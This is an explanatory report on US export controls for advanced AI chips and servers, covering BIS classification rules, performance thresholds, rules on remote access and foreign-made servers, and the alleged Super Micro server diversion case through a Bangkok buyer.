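# Export Controls on AI Servers, and How Restricted Computing Power Reaches China Through Cloud Rental and Intermediaries

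## Chips, servers, rented computing and US export law

Export controls are rules that require a seller to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for civilian goods that also have military uses. On 7 October 2022, BIS imposed controls, aimed mainly at China, on the most powerful artificial intelligence chips and the computers that contain them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those controls a year later.

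BIS gives a military reason for the controls. In its latest rule on the subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it says a hostile state could use AI models trained and run on such chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional ones, spy and sabotage over computer networks, steal algorithms, and spread disinformation. GZERO Media, a news outlet, describes a second aim, to keep America's lead in the AI race. The two aims could justify controls of different breadth, because a Chinese chatbot company matters to the second but may not matter to the first. The same server can help design a missile or answer shoppers' questions, so BIS restricts supply to whole countries and to every company based in them, without waiting for evidence of military use. It exempts one civilian use, software that ranks or recommends products and posts, but only in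 its rules on rented computing.

### From designer to tenant

Most AI chips are designed by companies without factories. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designs its chips and pays a fabricator, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The fabricator forms the circuits on a silicon wafer. A packaging and testing company (an "OSAT") then turns the wafer into finished chips, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Under the usual contract, Nvidia owns the chips by the end of this stage, but the factories hold them and nobody is using them yet.

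US export law applies as early as chip fabrication and packaging. When a fabricator or packager ships a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-center chip unless the parties can show otherwise. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) sets out the procedures for rebutting this presumption.

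Next, a contract manufacturer mounts the chips on a circuit board, commonly eight to a board for the larger machines. The manufacturer has possession of the chips during assembly and may also own them, depending on whether, under its contract, Nvidia sold it the chips or only hired it to assemble the boards.

The boards go to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell, which adds ordinary processors, memory, power supplies, cooling and a case. The server maker now owns and holds the chips, and runs them only to test the machine. Some finished servers contain only a handful of AI chips, but GZERO Media describes them as refrigerator-sized and weighing several thousand pounds.

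A server maker may sell directly to whoever will run the machine, but it often sells through a distributor or reseller. A distributor can own a server for a few days without ever handling it, while a freight company or warehouse holds it. The paperwork names a buyer and a destination, but the server may end up elsewhere, so somebody has to check where it actually goes.

The data-center operator buys the server, installs it and connects it to power and a network. It usually owns the chip and has physical possession of it. But some operators lease their machines, and others rent only floor space and electricity to a cloud company that brings its own servers, so one firm owns the chip and another has it in its building. An operator may run its own programs on the chips or rent the chips out.

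The last party is the tenant, the customer who rents the computing power but neither owns nor holds the hardware. It logs in over a network, perhaps from another continent, and runs its programs on the chip. The tenant may also resell the capacity to its own customer, in which case the real user is one step further from the machine.

Each seller in this chain deals with the next buyer and takes much of what happens afterward on trust. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify where and how they use the machines and to submit to inspections, but a certificate is reliable only if the signer is honest.

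### What needs a license

BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These rules apply to an item wherever it is and whoever has it, so they bind many companies that have never done business in the United States. In the simplest case, an export is a shipment out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* extends the rules to shipments from one foreign country to another, and *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* extends them to any change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. If a Thai company sells a server to its neighbor across the street, the sale is therefore an in-country transfer, even though the server crossed no border and no American took part.

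Chips made in Taiwan come under the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment. A controlled foreign-made chip remains subject to the EAR even when it is built into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

An exporter first classifies the product. Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which the exporter uses to find the restrictions that apply. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, sorted chiefly by a measure of computing speed called total processing performance, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The exporter then checks the destination, the end user and the end use, which BIS treats as separate grounds for requiring a license. Suppose a dealer is selling an Nvidia server.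 If the server is going to Shanghai, the dealer needs a license because of the destination. If it is going to the Tokyo branch of a Beijing company, the dealer needs one because of the end user. If a Japanese data center is buying it to rent a large amount of computing to that Beijing company, the dealer needs a license only because of the end use. BIS added this last requirement on 19 November 2026.

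An exporter can still ship chips that require a license if BIS approves its application. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications, and *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the current policy. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications to export most advanced chips to the countries of greatest concern. It considers certain less powerful chips for China case by case, and it presumes that it will approve exports to several other groups of countries. License exceptions let an exporter ship without applying if the transaction meets stated conditions.

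Country Group D:5 contains the countries of greatest concern, those under a US arms embargo. *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a legal analysis on Mondaq, listed China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and about 18 others. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules always name Macau separately.

Under controls based on geography alone, a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Singapore and order its chips there. BIS responded with what is in effect a headquarters test, in force since 17 November 2023. Supplying a company anywhere outside the United States now requires a license if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain, so a license is required for a Malaysian firm whose Dutch owner belongs to a group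 in Shenzhen.

For about a year, exporters were unsure whether this test still applied. In January 2025 BIS had folded it into *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a much larger worldwide licensing scheme generally known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that scheme's new requirements. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the resulting doubt about whether the older control had lapsed too. BIS said in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. In June 2026 BIS added, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the control had also remained in force for products containing the chips. On BIS's reading,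 an exporter that sold these items to a Chinese subsidiary abroad in that period needed a license, even if it was confused about the rules.

BIS puts particular companies, institutes and people on the Entity List, and suppliers then generally need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, including items that would not otherwise be controlled. A listed company can try to get around this by using a company with a different name. BIS wrote a rule to extend the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but in November 2025 it suspended the rule for one year, until 9 November 2026 unless it extends the suspension.

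Much of this depends on what the seller knew. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes not only certainty but also an "awareness of a high probability" that something is so. Investigators may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or, as BIS noted in 2004, from willful avoidance of them. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog dates this standard in the EAR to 1996 and summarizes it as the question "What did you really think was happening?" A reseller who receives an order for hundreds of servers from a new trading company with no data center, and who asks nothing, would struggle to answer that question. But a seller who makes an honest mistake because a customer used good forgeries may lack knowledge under the standard, and prosecutors then have to look further down the supply chain.

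### Three routes to computing power

A Chinese company that wants to train a large AI model on American chips can try to buy them under a license, get them through diversion, or use them remotely.

A licensed purchase gives a Chinese buyer the machines outright. The buyer can install them in its own building in China and run them day and night for years, subject to the license's conditions. BIS has the most control over this route because it sees the application before anything ships and can refuse it. For several years it would probably have refused. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS moved Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, subject to security requirements. The purchase itself is lawful, but it is an offense for the buyer or seller to lie in the application or break the license's conditions.

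Diversion also gives the user physical possession of the hardware, but without permission. Typically an exporter ships the servers to a company in a third country, lawfully or with papers that look lawful, and that company or a later buyer sends them on. BIS now considers the risk of diversion unacceptable in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Authorities can charge several acts: the first export, if the exporter knew where the goods would end up; the false statement about the end user; the unlicensed reexport; and an unlicensed transfer between two companies in the transit country. Each leaves evidence in invoices, shipping records and serial numbers.

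Once the servers are in China, tracing them is of little use. GZERO Media writes that US law has no jurisdiction there and that local vendors may sell the chips freely. Public records show that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026. GZERO's account seems right in practice, but the text of the EAR also covers resales inside China, because changing the end user of a controlled item is the definition of an in-country transfer. The United States has no practical way to arrest the vendor, so enforcement concentrates on people and companies outside China.

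With remote access, the company uses the chips without possessing them. The operator can cut off its access, and the company must send its data to someone else's data center. These drawbacks may matter less than they seem for training a model, because the company can download the finished model and keep it after the lease ends. The chips stay in Malaysia or Japan, where an inspector would find all of them in their racks.

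For years, US export law controlled rented computing less than any other route. BIS had advised that computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. In May 2025, BIS warned that it might still put foreign companies on the Entity List for training certain dangerous models on behalf of Chinese firms, even where no export violation had occurred, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

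Delivering servers to a data center is a separate act from renting them out, and BIS reads the old law on delivery more strictly than many companies did. The control of November 2023 applies to shipments "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that these words always covered more than shipments to such a company. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, BIS also considers a server to be "for" a Chinese company that paid for it through others, or that rents more than half of a data center's total computing power. If courts accept this, some suppliers broke the law before November 2026 by delivering servers to a lawful owner in a friendly country, even though renting out the same servers was not itself an offense. BIS has invited companies in that position to report themselves. WilmerHale more cautiously describes the earlier law on indirect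 access as "less settled", and a supplier that relied on BIS's published advice about cloud services would have a fair argument in its defense.

The November 2026 rule requires a license for hardware intended for large-scale rental to Chinese companies. If an operator later switches a server to such rental, the rule treats the change as an in-country transfer, so the operator may need a license even though the server has not moved.

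### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases its first controls on advanced AI chips and computers containing them.
- **17 November 2023:** The headquarters test takes effect.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it.
- **13 January 2026:** BIS opens exports of H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review.
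- **19 November 2026:** BIS publishes the remote-access rule, which takes effect the same day.

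## How the chip rules reach complete servers such as the DGX

The DGX H100 is an Nvidia-branded server with eight H100 chips, two ordinary Intel processors and the switches that connect the H100s to one another. Other server makers build similar machines around the same eight-chip board, which Nvidia sells as the HGX. Buyers usually receive H100s on a board or inside a server, so a control on loose chips alone would have achieved little.

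The US government included servers from the start. In late August 2022, it sent Nvidia and its American competitor AMD notices limiting their exports to China, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the first rule. Nvidia told investors at the time that its notice covered the A100 and H100 chips and any system containing them, including the DGX. In October, BIS turned these private notices into a public rule that created ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090.

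### The 2022 limits and the chips Nvidia designed around them

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered only chips that reached both of its limits. The limit on computing speed was 4,800, which exporters calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit on communication was 600 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting data exchanged with its memory. Communication matters because developers train large models on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, which must constantly exchange results.

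Nvidia's A100 slightly exceeded both limits. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing speed but with its main chip-to-chip link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with the H100, cutting the link from 900 to 400 and selling the result as the H800. The A800 and H800 both stay below 600 even when each chip's slower connection to the rest of the server is included. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. This mattered legally because the 2022 entry also applied to chips that a user could program up to 600.

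Nvidia could lawfully sell these chips to China for about a year. A slower link slows training somewhat, but engineers can arrange the work so that less data crosses it. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated in its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, enough to fill 256 eight-chip servers. V3 performed about as well as some leading American models at the time, so the communication limit does not seem to have hindered training much.

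### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) rewrote 3A090. BIS dropped the communication limit, although in the same document it told a public commenter that it had kept the limit. It also replaced the old measure of computing speed, which exporters had criticized because it depended on the word "operations", which neither BIS nor the industry defined consistently.

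The new measure is total processing performance (TPP). It starts from the multiply-accumulate, a step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bits per number)

The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations in their data sheets. An exporter can therefore multiply the data sheet's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip usually works faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same rating for each number format. Where the ratings differ, the exporter uses the highest.

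For the version of the H100 in the DGX, Nvidia gives a peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The chip's TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. The result is the same with 16-bit numbers, because the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the data, but exporters leave that figure out of the calculation.

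Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of its logic silicon made with non-planar transistors. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of such silicon, which gives it a performance density of about 19.4.

BIS combined the two measures in two paragraphs of 3A090:

- **3A090.a** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
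- **3A090.b** covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Later amendments did not change these numbers, but BIS has since added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. In January 2026 it also used TPP to define which chips, including the H200, would get case-by-case review for export to China.

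The rules measure density because, under a limit on TPP alone, a Chinese buyer could have ordered more small chips to get the same computing power. Nvidia's L4, a low-power chip for running finished models, has a TPP of about 1,940, well under half of the 4,800 threshold, but eight of them have about as much computing power as one H100. Because the L4 is small, its density is about 6.6, so 3A090.a covers it. A designer can get below the density limit by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but the chip then costs more to make.

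BIS excluded chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. This exclusion covers most gaming cards, but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest at the time, which has a TPP of about 5,285. For such cards and for 3A090.b chips, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Under the 2023 terms, a seller to China notified BIS and waited 25 days to learn whether BIS objected. The exception does not cover a DGX, because it contains data-center chips that meet 3A090.a.

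The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications, and the ratings are calculated as above. The link speed is for NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Below the limit | 3A090.a |
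| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Controlled | 3A090.a |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Below the limit | 3A090.a |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 6.6 | None | Below the limit | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | about 5,285 | 8.7 | None | Below the limit | 3A090.a |

The A800 and H800 computed as fast as the chips they replaced, so they came under control as soon as BIS stopped considering the speed of the connection between chips.

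Nvidia listed examples of the affected products in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 October 2023, including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. It said the license requirement also covered any system containing one or more of them, including the DGX and HGX. The filing was a warning to investors and did not settle how the law applied, but Nvidia counted its servers as covered even though it had a strong commercial reason to read the rule narrowly.

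BIS had given companies 30 days to prepare. In the rule itself, it defended the short notice by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But a week later, Nvidia reported that the government had put the requirement into effect immediately for the company's data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400, and its performance density of 2.9 was under 3.2, so neither part of 3A090.b covered it. Any published threshold encourages chipmakers to design chips just below it. A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but exporters would also find it harder to tell whether they needed a license.

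### One chip decides for the whole server

ECCN 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain integrated circuits, "any of which" meets or exceeds the limits of 3A090.a. Each H100 in a DGX H100 has a TPP of 15,832, above the limit of 4,800, so one chip is enough to bring the server under the control. The eight chips' combined TPP of 126,656 does not affect the classification. The same control applies to a desktop workstation with a single H100 and to the eight-chip HGX board, which is an electronic assembly even before a server maker puts it in a case.

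The same wording also leaves out servers built from many weaker chips. A server with eight chips of 1,500 TPP each would have three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, but neither it nor a hall filled with such servers would fall under 4A090, because no single chip reaches 1,600.

Some exporters asked how 4A090 relates to 4A003, an older entry for powerful computers that adds up the performance of several chips. BIS replied that the two entries use different measures, and that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on "the performance of a single chip". If a computer exceeds the limits of both 4A003 and 4A090, the exporter has to consider both entries.

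Another company objected that 4A090 resembled the "see-through" rules for military equipment, under which one controlled part can bring an entire civilian product under control. It wanted BIS to exempt computers containing a single 3A090 chip unless somebody had installed the chip to evade the license requirement. BIS refused, because exporters could otherwise get around the chip control by building chips into larger products. It also denied that this was a see-through rule, since installing the chip changes the technical characteristics of the computer, which then gets its own classification. That distinction makes little difference to an exporter, but BIS had good reason to refuse the exemption. A smuggler can remove a chip from a server with ordinary tools, and under the exemption an inspector would have had to guess why somebody installed it.

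BIS takes a similarly strict view of assembly. In answer to a question about technical know-how, it said that even inserting a card into a slot may amount to "development" or "production" of a controlled computer. A dealer therefore can't avoid the license requirement by shipping an ordinary server and an H100 card separately. The card needs a license by itself, and the know-how needed to bring the computer over the limit may need one too.

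BIS wrote one control in 2022 that depends on the whole installation. It restricts supplies for a "supercomputer" in China. Wilson Sonsini's summary defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers), or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. About 190 DGX H100s within that space would reach the double-precision threshold, based on Nvidia's figures for the H100's fastest double-precision mode.

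A sum of this kind is much harder for a seller to check than the rating of a chip. An H100's rating is the same for every seller and does not depend on who owns the server. One exporter pointed out to BIS that a Chinese operator could begin below the limit and later upgrade quietly with equipment from other suppliers. The seller's paperwork, though accurate at delivery, would then be out of date. In 2023, BIS asked whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly qualify as supercomputers, and how it might exclude them.

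Still, the number of chips affects what a buyer can do with them, and BIS recognized this in the same document when it invited proposals for exempting chips that could work together only in small groups. In its example, a product could contain up to 256 AI chips communicating at full speed, but its connection to anything outside the group would be limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would use a cryptographic signature to recognize the others. A buyer could then train small or medium-sized models but would have difficulty combining thousands of chips to train a large one. The idea is attractive because it separates the dangerous use from the harmless ones, but it requires hardware that well-funded buyers cannot alter even when they physically possess the machine.

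BIS later wrote rules that do add up TPP across chips. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule contained a license exception for up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits the total computing power that a data center provides to Chinese companies. Both totals are based on the ratings of individual chips, and neither rule changes how an exporter classifies a DGX.

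### Servers classified under encryption and other entries

Modern servers encrypt stored data and network traffic, and the control list has had separate entries for encryption products for decades. ECCN 5A002 covers many products with strong encryption, and 5A992 includes those sold on the mass market. An exporter who classified an AI server under either number might never have checked 4A090.

BIS tried to prevent this in 2022 by extending the license requirement to items "identified elsewhere" on the control list that met or exceeded the performance limits of 3A090 or 4A090. A server under 5A002 kept its number but needed the same license as one under 4A090. Exporters complained that their compliance software could not handle the change, because it looked up restrictions by product number and two products with the same number could now have different restrictions.

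In October 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with new ".z" paragraphs in nine existing entries. Seven cover hardware (3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A002, 5A004 and 5A992) and two cover encryption software (5D002 and 5D992). BIS chose the letter because no entry had yet used it, so anyone reading a shipping document would recognize it. An ordinary mass-market server with encryption stays elsewhere in 5A992, while one containing an H100 goes into 5A992.z.

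BIS also excluded hardware under the new paragraph 5A002.z from License Exception ENC, which covers many encryption products and had covered some AI hardware before October 2022. It required sellers to print the ECCNs of .z, 3A090 and 4A090 items on the commercial invoice, and to identify .z items in the electronic export filing. An investigator can now search the filings for .z items, but will find only those that the exporter classified honestly.

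The DGX H100 can therefore be classified in more than one way. As a general-purpose computer containing 3A090.a chips, it meets the description in 4A090.a. If its encryption places it in the encryption category, the exporter uses 5A002.z or 5A992.z, depending on the type of encryption and how Nvidia sells the machine. Manufacturers normally determine the classification and tell distributors, and they can ask BIS for a ruling. All three entries carry the same license requirement for advanced chips, so a dealer cannot avoid it by choosing an encryption entry. Anyone searching trade records for AI servers has to look for all three.

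Some machines with powerful chips fall outside these entries. BIS explained that 4A090 applies to general-purpose computers, which exclude machines such as network-security appliances and DNA sequencers. It also did not intend the controls for telecommunications equipment such as routers. Exporters must classify such a machine without regard to the chip inside it. This leaves some room for a dishonest seller to label a server an "appliance", though a rack of eight H100s is difficult to disguise. If someone later removes the chips from an excluded machine and sells them, 3A090 applies to the chips again.

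### Servers assembled in Taiwan or Mexico

Many AI servers never pass through the United States. If a Taiwanese company assembles a server in Mexico from H100s made in Taiwan and sells it to a buyer in Shanghai, the server still needs a US license under the advanced computing foreign direct product rule, which has two conditions.

The first condition is about how the item was made. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 version of the rule, a foreign-made item qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a factory that is, or has a major component that is, a direct product of such technology. The item must also be listed in 3A090, 4A090 or one of the hardware .z paragraphs, or be certain related technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment and software, so an H100 made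 by TSMC meets this condition. The assembled server is listed in 4A090 or a .z paragraph, and it contains a chip that is already subject to US law.

The second condition concerns where the item is going, and BIS has widened it twice. In 2022 the producer or seller had to know that the item was destined for China, or would go into another product destined for China. In 2023 BIS extended this to several dozen countries, mainly in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The January 2025 version covers items destined for "any location worldwide".

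The 2025 wording was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so its future was uncertain until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of that rule but kept the worldwide scope. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the retained scope part of "a major development". A covered server is now subject to the EAR from the day it is made, even if its first buyer is in Germany. That buyer may need no license. But if it sells the server to China two years later, nobody has to prove what TSMC or the assembler knew about the destination during production.

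Foreign manufacturers had responded to the 2022 rule by complaining that they could not know enough about their products to comply. They had to find out which American software and machines their suppliers used, and where a component would end up. One commenter predicted that some would break the law through ignorance. BIS accepted that the burden had grown and offered a model certificate that suppliers can pass down the supply chain. Under the worldwide scope, jurisdiction no longer depends on a product's destination, but sellers still have to consider the destination when they work out whether they need a license.

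A chip factory may not know the TPP of a chip that another company designed. In 2023, BIS therefore added a warning sign that factories can check themselves when the customer is headquartered in China or another D:5 country. If the chip will contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory must investigate further. It can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the usual transistor density of its manufacturing process. The H100 would meet both conditions, since it has about 80 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory.

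Foreign companies sometimes seek relief under the *de minimis* rule, which keeps a foreign-made product outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. If a server made in Mexico costs $300,000 and contains $60,000 of controlled American parts, the share is 20 percent, which is below the usual limit, so the parts alone do not bring the server under the EAR.

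The *de minimis* calculation rarely helps the seller of an AI server. BIS treats the *de minimis* rule and the foreign direct product rule as separate grounds for jurisdiction, so a product that stays below 25 percent can still be subject to the EAR as a foreign direct product. An H100 also accounts for so much of a server's price that a machine with American-made chips would usually exceed 25 percent anyway. Under the November 2026 rule, Morrison Foerster explains, there is no *de minimis* level when the seller knows that a server is going to a data center serving Chinese companies and will provide computing above the limit.

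These rules could have stopped legitimate manufacturing, because chips cross several borders before they become a server. BIS first issued a temporary general license, valid from 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023, that let companies headquartered outside China and other restricted countries keep assembling and testing controlled products in China for customers elsewhere. A newer license exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, serves a similar purpose but does not allow shipments to China. It lets private companies send chips and boards to factories and warehouses in other countries if the final customers are outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The companies must record how many controlled items enter and leave each facility and update these records at least every six months.

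BIS kept this exception when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It has mattered more since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licenses for Malaysia and Thailand, where server makers have factories. The exception also creates a risk, because a warehouse can receive large numbers of chips without a license before anyone has identified the final customer. BIS relies on the company's own count to show that all the chips left for permitted buyers.

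### Why the 2023 rule added the headquarters test

The 2022 license requirement depended on where a server was being sent, so a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad could buy DGX servers without a license unless the subsidiary was on the Entity List or the seller knew of a forbidden use. A subsidiary in Singapore could let its parent use the machines remotely from China, or have someone carry them across the border. The foreign direct product rule could not prevent this by itself, because a server can be subject to US law and still not need a license for export to Singapore.

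BIS therefore made two changes in October 2023. It extended the destination-based license requirement from China and Macau to the larger set of D-group countries, citing the risk that buyers there would pass the items on. It also added the headquarters test to cover subsidiaries of Chinese companies everywhere else. BIS generally presumed that it would refuse sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, but approve sales to other companies in the additional countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes BIS's later claim that the test also covered rented computing as a likely surprise to many companies.

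The test depends on the seller having good information about ownership. BIS put it into force while still asking the public how to define a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and whether sellers could get the information they needed to apply the definition. A subsidiary that carries its parent's name is easy to recognize, but it is much harder to identify a private company owned by two holding companies in places where company registers are closed. The seller also has little incentive to keep investigating, because it wants the order.

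BIS expected the 2023 changes to produce only 200 additional license applications a year. It had predicted 1,700 a year from the 2022 rule and received fewer. This may be partly because sellers do not apply for licenses that BIS has said it will probably refuse. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of Chinese demand for these servers.

The headquarters test also does not help when the buyer really is foreign-owned. In 2024, a Thai-owned trading company in Bangkok could have ordered DGX servers for Thailand without failing the test. The seller needed a license only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the company planned to send them on to China.

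## Super Micro servers sold through a Bangkok company

In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three men of using a buyer of this kind to send Super Micro servers to China, in the largest American case so far about a server maker's products. Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1 and say only that it is in Southeast Asia. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, cites anonymous sources who identified the buyer as OBON Corp. of Bangkok. The same sources said that some of the servers allegedly went to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company.

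Neither OBON nor Alibaba appears in the indictment, and as of May 2026 US authorities had not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips, according to Quartz (2026).

### The defendants and their pleas

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment, which a federal court in Manhattan unsealed on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a US citizen aged 71, co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

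Prosecutors charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods out of the United States, and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the other two up to five years each. Because these are conspiracy charges, the government does not have to trace every server to a Chinese customer, but it must prove that each defendant knowingly joined the plan.

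Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to a federal court filing cited in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Three match the March charges, and the fourth concerns obstruction of justice. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury has weighed the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he pleaded under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate. The court set his sentencing for 8 September 2027. That would leave him time to testify against the others, though courts also delay sentencing for other reasons.

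Liaw pleaded not guilty and was released on a $5 million bond. At the time of Sun's plea, the court had scheduled Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026, and Chang was still a fugitive. Sun's plea establishes only Sun's guilt, so the government still has to prove its case against Liaw and Chang. Most of what follows is the government's account.

### What the $2.5 billion and the $510 million measure

News reports give different figures for the size of the case because they cite numbers from the indictment that measure different things. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters in March that prosecutors had charged the men with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American technology to China. GZERO Media puts the illegal shipments at $510 million.

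Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted at least $510 million of American-assembled servers to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not publicly given a total for the whole period, so the $510 million should not be treated as the full alleged diversion. Nor have they accounted for $2.5 billion of servers in China.

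The Justice Department alleges that the defendants showed inspectors thousands of replica, or "dummy", servers. If each dummy took the place of one missing server, this would suggest that the total is well above $510 million. In a separate Taiwanese case, GZERO Media reports, 74 servers were worth roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 940 servers. At $300,000, a more typical price for an older machine with eight H100s, it would buy 1,700. The inference is rough, partly because an FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* spoke of "hundreds of servers".

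Prosecutors probably limited the smaller figure to American-assembled servers because the smuggling charge concerns goods leaving the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule may also explain the three weeks. Companies were due to comply with it from 15 May 2025, but BIS shelved it that month. Until then, a buyer in Thailand had good reason to take delivery before the deadline. The Justice Department does not make this connection in its announcements.

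### From the order to the inspection

Prosecutors say the deception began inside Super Micro, where Liaw and Chang worked closely with brokers who had customers in China and directed certain Company-1 executives to place orders for servers. The Indian Express dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, the month BIS announced the headquarters test. Know-your-customer checks are supposed to tell the seller who the real customer is, but two of Super Micro's own senior people allegedly knew already and wanted the company's records to show somebody else.

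The next safeguard was the end-user declaration. The defendants and Company-1 executives allegedly sent Super Micro knowingly false documents and messages stating that Company-1 would use the servers itself. Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers. BIS did not require a license for a genuine Thai customer at the time, so no official had to review the sale before the servers left. The declaration therefore took the place of the license application required for a sale to China.

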